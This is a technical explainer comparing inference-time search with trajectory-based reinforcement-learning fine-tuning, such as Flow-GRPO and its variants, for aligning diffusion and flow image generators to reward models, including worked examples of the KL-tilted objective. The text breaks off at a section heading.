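# Aligning diffusion and flow models to a reward: search at inference compared with trajectory-based fine-tuning

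## Generators, rewards and the target of alignment

Diffusion models and flow models are neural networks that turn random noise into images, protein structures or text. They learn from a large collection of examples and produce outputs that resemble them. Users usually want something more specific, such as a picture with exactly the objects the prompt names, a picture people like, or a protein backbone that a real chain of amino acids could fold into. When a function can score finished outputs for such a quality, researchers call the score a reward. Aligning the generator to the reward means making high-scoring outputs more frequent while keeping the rest of what the model has learned.

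Developers can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and use more computation on each output. The simplest way to do the latter is to generate several outputs and keep the best. The best-known fine-tuning methods treat generation as a long chain of random steps and adjust the probability of each step. Many of the fastest generators have no such chain, because they compute the output from a single noise vector in one to five runs of the network, with no randomness after the start. How these generators work determines whether fine-tuning can do without the chain and what search offers as an alternative to fine-tuning.

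### How a flow model makes an image

Training mixes a real image x₀ with a vector z of independent Gaussian random numbers, in proportions that depend on a time t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·z

At t = 0 this is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line at the constant rate z − x₀. The network receives xₜ, t and the text prompt, and learns by least squares to predict that rate. It cannot get the rate exactly right, because many different pairs of image and noise lead to the same xₜ. The best available prediction is the average over those pairs:

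v(x, t) = E[z − x₀ | xₜ = x]

This function is the velocity field. With its sign reversed, it points from the current state towards the average of the clean images that could have produced that state, and multiplying the reversed velocity by t gives the change still needed to reach that average. This straight-line method is called rectified flow. *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching* (2025) notes that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3 uses it.

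To make a new image, a program draws new starting noise z and follows the field back from t = 1 to t = 0 in K steps of length h = 1/K. Each step replaces xₜ with xₜ − h·v(xₜ, t) and requires one run of the network.

A single sampling step would produce a blur. At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, so the velocity there is z minus the mean of all the images that fit the prompt, and one full step from z lands on that mean. Small steps work because xₜ gradually becomes more consistent with some images than others, which narrows the average and bends the sampling path. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) stresses that the true velocity field itself produces curved paths, so a better-trained network would not straighten them.

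Diffusion models, the older family, usually describe the same process through the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. The score points from a noisy state towards more likely ones. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show that a fixed formula converts a score into a velocity and back, so most of what holds for one family carries over to the other.

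### Samplers with and without fresh noise

The stepping rule above approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so a program that follows it is called an ODE sampler. An SDE sampler follows a stochastic differential equation and adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Both can use the same trained network. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) proved that every diffusion process of this kind has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution at every time t. Lai and colleagues show more generally that a family of SDEs shares those distributions, and the user can choose the amount of noise after training. The fresh noise spreads the samples out, an added push along the score moves them back towards dense regions, and the two effects cancel. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) uses this result to give a deterministic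 flow model the random steps that its training method needs.

Two samplers can share the same distribution at every time without sharing paths, a distinction that Ranganath and Singhal (2026) also draw in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*. Suppose the distribution is the same bell curve at every time. A deterministic sampler can leave each point where it is, so the start fixes the end. A stochastic sampler can give each point a small random kick and shrink it slightly towards zero, in the proportion that keeps the bell curve unchanged. After enough kicks, a point's position bears no relation to where it began. All the randomness in an ODE sampler comes from the starting noise, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out, while an SDE sampler also draws randomness along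 the way.

The equality is exact only for a perfect score and infinitely small steps. Song and colleagues ran both kinds of sampler for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better. With one noise schedule, the stochastic and deterministic samplers scored 3.24 and 3.59 respectively. With another, they scored 4.98 and 15.41. But with an adaptive solver, the deterministic sampler could use over 90% fewer function evaluations without visible harm to the images. The number of function evaluations (NFE) is how many times the generator network runs for one output, and it is the usual measure of the compute an output takes.

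### Few-step generators

Few-step generators turn noise into an image in about one to five network evaluations. Some learn to jump along the sampling path, and others learn to match the distribution of finished images regardless of the path.

Consistency models belong to the first group. They map any point on an ODE path to the path's endpoint, the clean image. They are trained to give the same output for neighbouring points on a path, and a boundary condition requires them to return their input unchanged at t = 0. Without that condition, a model that produced the same image for every input would satisfy the training objective perfectly. Flow maps generalise consistency models by mapping a point at one time to its path's position at any other time, so a consistency model is a flow map whose destination is always t = 0. MeanFlow, a recent variant, learns the average velocity between the two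 times, whereas an ordinary flow model learns the velocity at an instant.

The second group grew out of distillation, in which a fast student model learns from a slow teacher. Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD) adds noise to the student's images and compares two scores at the noisy points. According to *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), the pretrained teacher supplies one score, and a second diffusion model estimates the other from the student's own output. The difference between the scores gives the direction in which the student must shift its images to look more like the teacher's. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced a successor, DMD2, which no longer needs a precomputed set of noise–image pairs. DMD2 adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, and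 updates the second diffusion model five times for every student update. It also allows students that take several steps to generate an image.

Two distilled image models recur in alignment experiments, SDXL-Turbo and SANA-Sprint. SDXL-Turbo is trained with Adversarial Diffusion Distillation, which combines a teacher's score with a discriminator to keep images sharp at very few steps, according to *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026). SANA-Sprint belongs to both groups, since *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes its training as a consistency objective plus a discriminator that works on noised samples. It has 0.6 billion parameters and generates 1024 × 1024 pixel images.

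In one-step use, any of these models is a fixed function G that turns starting noise z and a prompt into an image, x₀ = G(z, prompt). The only randomness is in the draw of z, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image. The starting noise is large but manageable. SD-Turbo, a smaller relative of SDXL-Turbo, works in a compressed image space of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, so its z has 16,384 entries.

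A generator that takes more than one step is not always a deterministic function of its starting noise. The multi-step procedure in *Consistency Models* (2023) jumps to a clean image, adds noise again and jumps once more, so the result also depends on the later noise. Such a sampler is deterministic only if the program draws all the noise vectors beforehand and holds them fixed. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had a related problem with a four-step text generator that chose its sampling times at random. They fixed the times to make the output a function of the starting noise. By contrast, an ordinary flow model that runs an ODE sampler for fifty steps is deterministic but slow.

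In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that most fine-tuning methods for alignment assume a multi-step random path, which a one-step deterministic generator lacks. Such a generator makes no random intermediate choices whose probability training could raise or lower.

### The rewards

Text-to-image studies often use the same few scoring functions. GenEval uses short prompts about objects, such as a photo of two clocks or of a red car beside a blue bench, and checks each image with an object detector for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. PickScore is a neural network trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. ImageReward also predicts human judgement of an image given its prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a single linear layer on top of CLIP, a network that turns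 images into vectors. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject can score well.

| Reward | What it scores | Usable gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Whether a detector finds what the prompt names | No |
| PickScore | Predicted human preference, given the prompt | Yes |
| ImageReward | Predicted human judgement, given the prompt | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Predicted visual appeal | Yes |
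| JPEG compressibility | Small file size | No |
| Protein designability | Whether a designed sequence folds back into the structure | No |

A gradient measures how a tiny change in the image would change the score. GenEval's checks end in yes or no, so a tiny change usually leaves the score the same, and methods must treat GenEval as a black box that returns only a value. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still reached a GenEval score of 0.97 out of 1 with a method that uses reward values alone, at an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier method.

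Whether a gradient is usable depends on every step from noise to score. Shin and colleagues scored generated text with a differentiable neural classifier, but the classifier reads discrete words, which gradients cannot easily pass through. Kim and colleagues add that a generator may be too large for efficient backpropagation, and that a gradient may reflect accidental local sensitivities of the reward model rather than a meaningful improvement. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, gradient-based estimates vary little but are heavily biased early in sampling, when the state is still mostly noise. Estimates that use only the reward's value are unbiased but get noisier as the image becomes clear.

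Each of these functions only approximates what people want, and optimising one too hard can cause reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality or diversity it should stand for falls. To detect this, researchers need a second measure that they have not optimised. When Shin and colleagues trained image generators on the aesthetic predictor, they used ImageReward to check for loss of meaning and a perceptual distance between samples to check for loss of variety. A study that optimised ImageReward itself could not use it as a check.

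The second measure can also mislead. In Shin and colleagues' text experiments, direct fine-tuning lowered perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity normally indicates better fluency, but here the variety of words also fell because the generator had begun to repeat itself. Shin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their results on the size of the damage call for some caution, though the repetition itself is easy to recognise.

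### The objective and its solution

To hold over-optimisation in check, most alignment methods charge a price for leaving the base model, the pretrained generator before any alignment. Write p_base(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x for a given prompt, r(x) for the reward, and q for any candidate distribution over outputs. The standard objective is to choose the q that maximises

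J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − λ·KL(q ‖ p_base)

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p_base) = E_q[log(q(x)/p_base(x))], which is zero when q equals the base distribution and grows as q concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely makes. The coefficient λ > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Shin and colleagues give in an appendix, takes three lines. Define a new distribution that multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

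p_tilt(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r(x)/λ) over the base model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = λ·log(p_tilt(x)/p_base(x)) + λ·log Z

Put this into J(q). The p_base terms cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(q ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals p_tilt, the reward-tilted distribution. So p_tilt is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is λ·log Z.

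Under this formula, when the rewards of two outputs differ by λ, the odds shift by a factor of e, about 2.7, in favour of the higher-reward one, whatever else the model can produce. An output with base probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method and note that it applies to every method with the same target. The formula alone does not provide samples, because computing Z would require scoring everything the model could generate for that prompt.

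Methods that work along a sampling path usually penalise divergence between whole paths, step by step. The sampler determines whether they reach the same tilted distribution of finished outputs. With a deterministic generator, one can instead tilt the distribution of the starting noise and leave the network unchanged.

### Three outcomes and a best-of-four

Suppose the base model can produce only three outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The outcome with the lowest reward goes from most likely to least likely, but it can still occur.

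Best-of-N reaches a similar result by drawing N outputs from the base model and keeping the one that a scoring model, the picker, ranks highest. Suppose N is 4 and the picker is perfect, so it always keeps the output with the highest true reward. The worst outcome is kept only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The best outcome is kept unless all four draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. The middle outcome has the remaining probability of about 0.35.

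| Distribution | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Best of 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 |

Best-of-4 has a higher mean reward than the tilted distribution at λ = 1 but also diverges further from the base. Its score on the objective is 1.53 − 0.56 = 0.97, below the tilted distribution's 1.03, as the derivation guarantees. A tilt with λ of about 0.75 would match its mean reward at a divergence of 0.53, so best-of-4 is close to optimal in this example but diverges slightly more than necessary.

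Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, whereas the tilted distribution also depends on their size. If the top reward were 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still choose that outcome 59% of the time, while the tilted distribution at λ = 1 would put more than 99.9% of its probability there. In practice, the candidates are ranked by a model such as PickScore, which makes errors. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is overrated and selected, so search can over-optimise too.

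### Who pays

Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's ordinary outputs approximate p_tilt. The developer does the training and reward evaluations up front, and risks damaging the base model. After that, generating an aligned output takes the same compute as generating an output did before fine-tuning. A new reward or a different λ generally requires another round of training.

Search leaves the model unchanged but adds computation every time someone requests an output. Shin and colleagues measured this on SD-Turbo, where one image took 0.06 seconds and had a mean aesthetic score of 6.09. Best-of-32 raised the score to 6.57 but took 2.51 seconds, about 44 times as long, which cancels most of the speedup from distillation. The number of function evaluations (NFE) doesn't account for the time spent on scoring and backpropagation. In the same test, a gradient-based search over the starting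 noise used 13 evaluations, compared with 32 for best-of-32, but still took 2.42 seconds.

Which route takes less computation therefore depends on how many outputs people will want under the same reward. Suppose a fine-tuning run takes as much computation as generating a million base images. Best-of-32 adds 31 images' worth of work to every output, so fine-tuning takes less computation overall after roughly 32,000 outputs, or sooner if the picker also needs a lot of computation. A company that uses one reward for millions of users would pass that mark quickly, but a laboratory that needs fifty protein backbones for a single experiment and will change its reward next month would not reach it.

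## How Flow-GRPO fine-tunes a model along a noisy sampling path

Reinforcement learning can use a black-box reward, which gives a score but no gradient. The generator produces images, the reward function scores them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires computing how a change in the weights would change an image's probability, which is hard for diffusion and flow models. Most methods avoid this problem by generating each image through a series of random steps whose probabilities are easy to compute. Flow-GRPO, published in 2025, does this for flow models, whose steps are normally deterministic.

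### From the probability of an image to the probability of a step

Write p_θ(x) for the probability density with which a generator with weights θ produces output x. The gradient of the average reward is

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[r(x)·∇_θ log p_θ(x)]

This is the policy-gradient identity. It holds because the average reward is the integral of r(x)·p_θ(x), where only p_θ depends on the weights, and the gradient of p_θ equals p_θ times the gradient of its logarithm. The right-hand side uses the reward's value but not its gradient. A program can estimate it by generating outputs, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averaging the results.

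A language model gives the log-probability directly, because it computes a probability for every word it writes. A diffusion model with a random sampler can reach the same image along infinitely many paths, and the image's density is an integral over all of them. An ODE sampler has only one path to each image, but finding the density then takes a lot of computation, because it requires estimating how much the velocity field stretches or squeezes space along that path.

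Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by applying the identity to the whole sampling path. Their method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that does not depend on the weights. This gives

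∇_θ E[r(x₀)] = E[r(x₀)·Σₜ ∇_θ log p_θ(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ)]

where h is the length of a step. Each step draws the next state from a Gaussian distribution. The network computes its mean μ_θ, and the sampler fixes its standard deviation s, so the log-density has a simple formula:

log p_θ(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ) = −‖xₜ₋ₕ − μ_θ(xₜ)‖² / (2s²) + constant

If the image scores well, the update moves the mean of each sampling step towards the point that the step reached with its random noise. If the program subtracts the average reward, the update for an image that scores below average moves each mean away from that point.

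In reinforcement learning terms, each partly denoised image is a state, choosing the next one is an action, and the only reward comes at the end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) still presents this as the natural way to frame the problem. Black and colleagues found that DDPO clearly outperformed a simpler method that retrains the model on its own outputs, giving more weight to those with high rewards. The simpler method uses the ordinary denoising loss, which only approximates the log-probability of an image.

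DDPO's formula does not work with an ODE sampler, because s is zero and each step leads to a single point. Even a slight change in the weights moves that point, and the old point has no probability under the new model. Su, Xue and Zhu (2026) met the same obstacle in *CrystalGRPO*, with a model that generates crystal structures. Different starting noises still lead to different rewards, but training has no step probability to raise or lower.

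### Adding noise to a flow model

*Flow-GRPO* replaces the flow model's ODE with an SDE that adds noise and offsets it with a drift along the score, ∇log p, where p is the density of the samples at time t. If σₜ is the chosen noise level, the noise adds the term ½σₜ²∇²p to the equation for how p changes over time. Since ∇²p = ∇·(p∇log p), adding ½σₜ²∇log p to the velocity cancels this term.

With the score written in terms of the velocity v, the sampling step for a rectified flow becomes

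xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·[v + (σₜ²/2t)·(xₜ + (1 − t)·v)] + σₜ√h·ε

where ε is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. The expression xₜ + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise that went into the image. Each step therefore removes somewhat more of the estimated noise than the ODE would, and then adds new noise. With σₜ = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary ODE step.

The noise level is σₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant the user chooses. The formula is infinite at t = 1, so the first step needs a finite value instead. With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps, the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.66 at t = 0.9, 0.22 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.1. The early steps can change the whole layout of an image, while the late ones barely alter it.

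*Flow-GRPO* reports that images from the noisy and deterministic samplers were visually indistinguishable at 40 steps. Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampler on crystals before any fine-tuning, and the noisy one produced the correct structure almost as often as the deterministic one, with either one attempt or twenty.

### One training update

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt, the program generates a group of G images and compares each image's reward with the others:

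Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result is called the advantage. Subtracting a constant from the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes its estimate less noisy. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

Suppose a prompt asks for four clocks and the group has four images. For counting prompts, *Flow-GRPO* divides each image's counting error by the requested number, here four, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the reward.

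| Image | Clocks | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The update makes every step on the paths to A and B more likely and every step on the path to D less likely. C has no effect on the update, although its count is wrong.

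An image's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so if all four images were bad, the least bad would still get a positive advantage. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by also comparing each reward with a running average over many prompts. The paper also found that training on the prompts with the highest rewards severely harmed the model, and that prompts of medium difficulty worked best.

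The program can make several updates from the same group of images. Once the first update has changed the weights, the images no longer come from the current model, so the program weights each step by the ratio

ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ) / p_old(xₜ₋ₕ | xₜ)

where p_old is the model that generated the images. The contribution of each step to the objective is

min(ρₜ·A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_c, 1 + ε_c)·A)

Here clip replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest limit. For image A, the objective stops rising once ρₜ passes 1 + ε_c, so making that step still more probable does not improve it further. For image D, the objective stops changing once ρₜ falls below 1 − ε_c. The Flow-GRPO experiments in *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used an ε_c of only 0.0001.

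The last part of the objective is a penalty for leaving the base model. It is β times the KL divergence between the step distributions of the current model and the base model, with β in the role of λ. Both distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their means:

KLₜ = ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σₜ²h) = (h/2)·(1/σₜ + σₜ(1 − t)/(2t))²·‖v_θ − v_base‖²

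With the noise level above, this is proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same change in velocity therefore incurs a penalty 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. This lets the model rearrange an image fairly freely early in sampling but keeps it close to the base model when it adds the final details.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

*Flow-GRPO* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks: following GenEval's prompts about objects, writing a given text on a sign, and scoring well on PickScore. Each group had 24 images of 512 × 512 pixels, and the noise level a was 0.7. Training ran on 24 A800 GPUs and used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. Sampling paths had 10 steps in training and 40 in testing.

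Fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on the positions of objects, from 0.50 to 0.95 on their number, and from 0.59 to 0.92 on writing text. PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

The GenEval training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, with duplicates removed, so the model scored 0.95 on prompts similar to those it was trained on. On 20 object classes absent from training, the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, a test with quite different objects and relations, the spatial-relations score rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the texture score fell slightly.

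To detect over-optimisation, *Flow-GRPO* also scored images generated from DrawBench, a varied set of prompts outside the training tasks. A higher DeQA score means less visual distortion.

| Reward in training | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
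| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval model did equally well on its task, but its images for other prompts became much worse. Quality scores for single images can miss a loss of variety. The PickScore model's scores stayed about the same without the penalty, but its images converged on one style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results.

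### Limiting over-optimisation

The KL penalty prevented most of this damage but lengthened training. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that after 2,000 training steps, a model with a KL penalty reached 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for a model without one. Two methods from 2025 try to prevent the damage without slowing training.

The first, GRPO-Guard, repairs the clipping. Wang and colleagues noticed that Flow-GRPO almost never clipped a step with a positive advantage. If Δμ is the difference between the old and the new mean, then

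log ρₜ = −‖Δμ‖²/(2σₜ²h) − Δμ·ε/(σₜ√h)

The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative, so a typical ratio lies below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit. In theory, the ratio still averages exactly 1 under the old model, but Wang and colleagues measured an average below 1 and found that no steps reached the upper limit. Clipping held back the updates that made bad images less probable but not those that made good images more probable.

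GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and rescales the rest, so that one clipping range suits every step. It also evens out the gradients, whose size had varied about twentyfold between steps. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and checked the results with three quality models, scaling the combined score so that the base model scored 1. In the text task, Flow-GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.94 but a quality score of only 0.88, while GRPO-Guard reached 0.93 and 0.99. GRPO-Guard helped less in the GenEval task, where it raised the quality score from 0.84 to 0.89. Clipping can slow a model's move towards images that the reward scores too highly but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it can't correct the reward.

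GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy. It compares each image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and applies the penalty to images that rank much higher under the training reward, about 10% of the total. GARDO also from time to time replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours variety.

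| Model, GenEval task | GenEval | HPSv3 (quality) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The HPSv3 score is the most useful check here, because GARDO's training does not use it. GARDO recovers most of the lost quality but stays slightly below the base model. The diversity score uses the same kind of image distance that GARDO rewards in training, so its rise above the base model is weaker evidence.

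Replacing the reference model also changes the target. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, the first stage would tilt the base distribution by exp(r/λ) and the second would tilt the result by exp(r/λ) again, which together would have the same effect as halving λ. The penalty then limits how fast the model moves away from the base distribution, but not how far. He and colleagues see this as an advantage. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, their model drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the base model and 28% for GRPO without a penalty.

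He and colleagues also found that it helps to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which is a simpler change. Suppose four images have PickScores of 22.01, 22.01, 22.00 and 21.98. Their advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, the same as for the four images of clocks, although the differences here are probably errors of the reward model. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns these errors into a full-strength training signal. Without the division, nearly equal rewards produce only a small update.

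Loss of variety matters most to users who generate many candidates and test them all. Su and colleagues therefore trained two versions of their crystal generator. One applies the KL penalty only in the early steps and more often found the right structure in a single attempt. The other applies the penalty along the whole path, protects valid structures that score below the group's average, and more often included the right structure among twenty candidates.

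### Training with noise and generating without it

Flow-GRPO trains the model to do well with a noisy sampler, but after training, users usually go back to the deterministic sampler, which is faster and more consistent. The two samplers agree when the network's score is accurate. Pretraining brings the network close to that accuracy, but fine-tuning for a reward on the finished image does nothing to preserve it at the intermediate steps.

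In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared noisy and deterministic sampling in models they had fine-tuned with DDPO. The base model had an ImageReward of 0.32. After training on that reward with the usual amount of noise, the model scored 0.92 with the noisy sampler and 0.84 with the deterministic one. Switching to the deterministic sampler therefore lost about an eighth of the gain. They also proved an upper bound on the gap between the two samplers' rewards that grows with the square of the noise level when the noise is high.

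More noise in training nevertheless helped up to a point. At 1.2 times the usual amount, the score with the deterministic sampler rose to 0.92, but at 1.5 times it fell to 0.77. *Flow-GRPO* found a similar pattern. With a = 0.1, the images in a group differed too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it to 1.0 didn't help further. Still larger values degraded the images so much that every reward was zero.

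The user has to find the right noise level by trial, because the network controls only the mean of each step. It can't learn to explore more where its predictions are less certain. *Flow-GRPO* mentions a speech generator, F5R-TTS, whose network predicts both the mean and the variance of its velocity. A pretrained flow model has no output for the variance, so this approach requires retraining it.

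### Which steps deserve the reward

Flow-GRPO gives every step on a path the same advantage, although some steps may have improved the image and others harmed it. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* tested this by finishing the image deterministically from each intermediate state and scoring the result. The reward often went up and down along a single path. In one example, a step lowered the reward on two paths, but training would have reinforced it because both final images scored well.

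The proposed remedy is to complete an image from the state before each step and another from the state after it, then reward the step by the change in score between them. This gives a more accurate signal, but scoring every step of a ten-step path would take 55 extra runs of the network.

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) limits the noise to a few steps instead. In its experiments, 4 of the 25 steps used the SDE and the rest used the ODE. The update leaves out the deterministic steps because they have no usable density. All the images in a group start from the same noise, so any difference in their rewards comes from the four noisy steps. As training goes on, the window of noisy steps moves from the early steps, which set the layout, to the later ones, which set the details.

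Li and colleagues compared MixGRPO with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO that adds noise at every step. They used the image model FLUX.1-dev, whose ImageReward is 1.09.

| Method | Steps in the update | Seconds per iteration | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 291 | 1.44 |
| DanceGRPO | 4 | 150 | 1.34 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 149 | 1.65 |

The time saved comes from updating on fewer steps, since DanceGRPO was just as fast when it updated on four. The higher score must come from where MixGRPO adds noise, how it moves the window, and a slightly cleaner way of adding the noise, which accounted for only 0.02. ImageReward was one of the training rewards, so the higher score is stronger evidence of efficient optimisation than of better images. When Li and colleagues trained on the preference model HPS-v2.1 alone, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt,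 fell from 0.388 to 0.372. DanceGRPO scored lower, at 0.349.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *E-GRPO* and put all the noise into one step at a time. They first showed that the model learns little from late steps. On 16-step paths, training on only the first eight steps gave higher rewards than training on all 16. Noise in a late step changed the images about as little as adding 10% random noise to the finished image, and the reward model scored the results almost the same.

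The spread of a noisy step depends on σₜ²h, so a longer step spreads the images further. E-GRPO merges several late steps into one noisy step, just long enough to pass a chosen threshold, and runs the others deterministically. Each group varies at only one step, so that step receives all the credit or blame. With HPS as the only reward, E-GRPO reached an HPS score of 0.391, compared with 0.378 for MixGRPO and 0.311 for the base model. The CLIP score fell again, from 0.388 to 0.355, so assigning credit more precisely did not prevent over-optimisation.

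All these repairs still need a path with several steps. Shortening the training paths from 40 steps to 10 made Flow-GRPO more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, even though the training images were visibly worse. Cutting them further to 5 steps brought no consistent gain and sometimes slowed training. Researchers have also tried Flow-GRPO on few-step generators, which still leave room for noise between steps. A one-step generator has no later step to remove added noise, so the noise would remain in the finished image. Without added noise, the step has no density, so Flow-GRPO cannot compute a ratio.

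## Why Adjoint Matching needs a sampler that forgets its starting noise

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to add noise to the sampler even for methods that can use the reward's gradient and so don't need step probabilities. When training includes a KL penalty along the sampling path, the noise determines which distribution the fine-tuned model ends up with. The right amount gives the reward-tilted distribution, and without noise the best solution is the base model itself.

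### Fine-tuning as steering

Stochastic optimal control studies how to steer a randomly moving system when steering has a cost. In this case the system is a partly denoised image, and a vector u pushes it at every step:

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + h·[b(xₜ, t) + σₜ·u(xₜ, t)] + σₜ√h·ε

Here b is the base model's own movement towards a clean image, σₜ is the noise level and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The difference between the fine-tuned and base velocities supplies the push. The problem is to choose the u that maximises

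E[r(x₀) − (λ/2)·∫‖u(xₜ, t)‖² dt]

while the starting noise z keeps its usual Gaussian distribution. The cost is Flow-GRPO's KL penalty written in terms of u. Each step contributes h‖u‖²/2, and the sum is the divergence between steered and base paths that begin at the same z.

For each z, the solution is a tilt of the outputs that the base sampler can reach from there:

p*(x₀ | z) = p_base(x₀ | z)·exp(r(x₀)/λ) / Z(z)

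where Z(z) is the average of exp(r(x₀)/λ) over those outputs. The target distribution p_tilt has a single Z, but here each start has its own. A start that usually leads to good images has a large Z(z), and dividing by it cancels the advantage. To reach p_tilt, the sampler would have to use such starts more often, which the fixed starting distribution rules out.

The bias disappears if the output is independent of the starting noise, because Z(z) is then the same for every z. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. At the opposite extreme, an ODE sampler maps each z to exactly one image, so exp(r(x₀)/λ) equals Z(z) and the tilt has no effect. The network's weights could still change, but without noise any change of path has an infinite KL divergence from the base path. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) also identifies the ODE sampler as the case with the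 largest bias.

### A one-dimensional case

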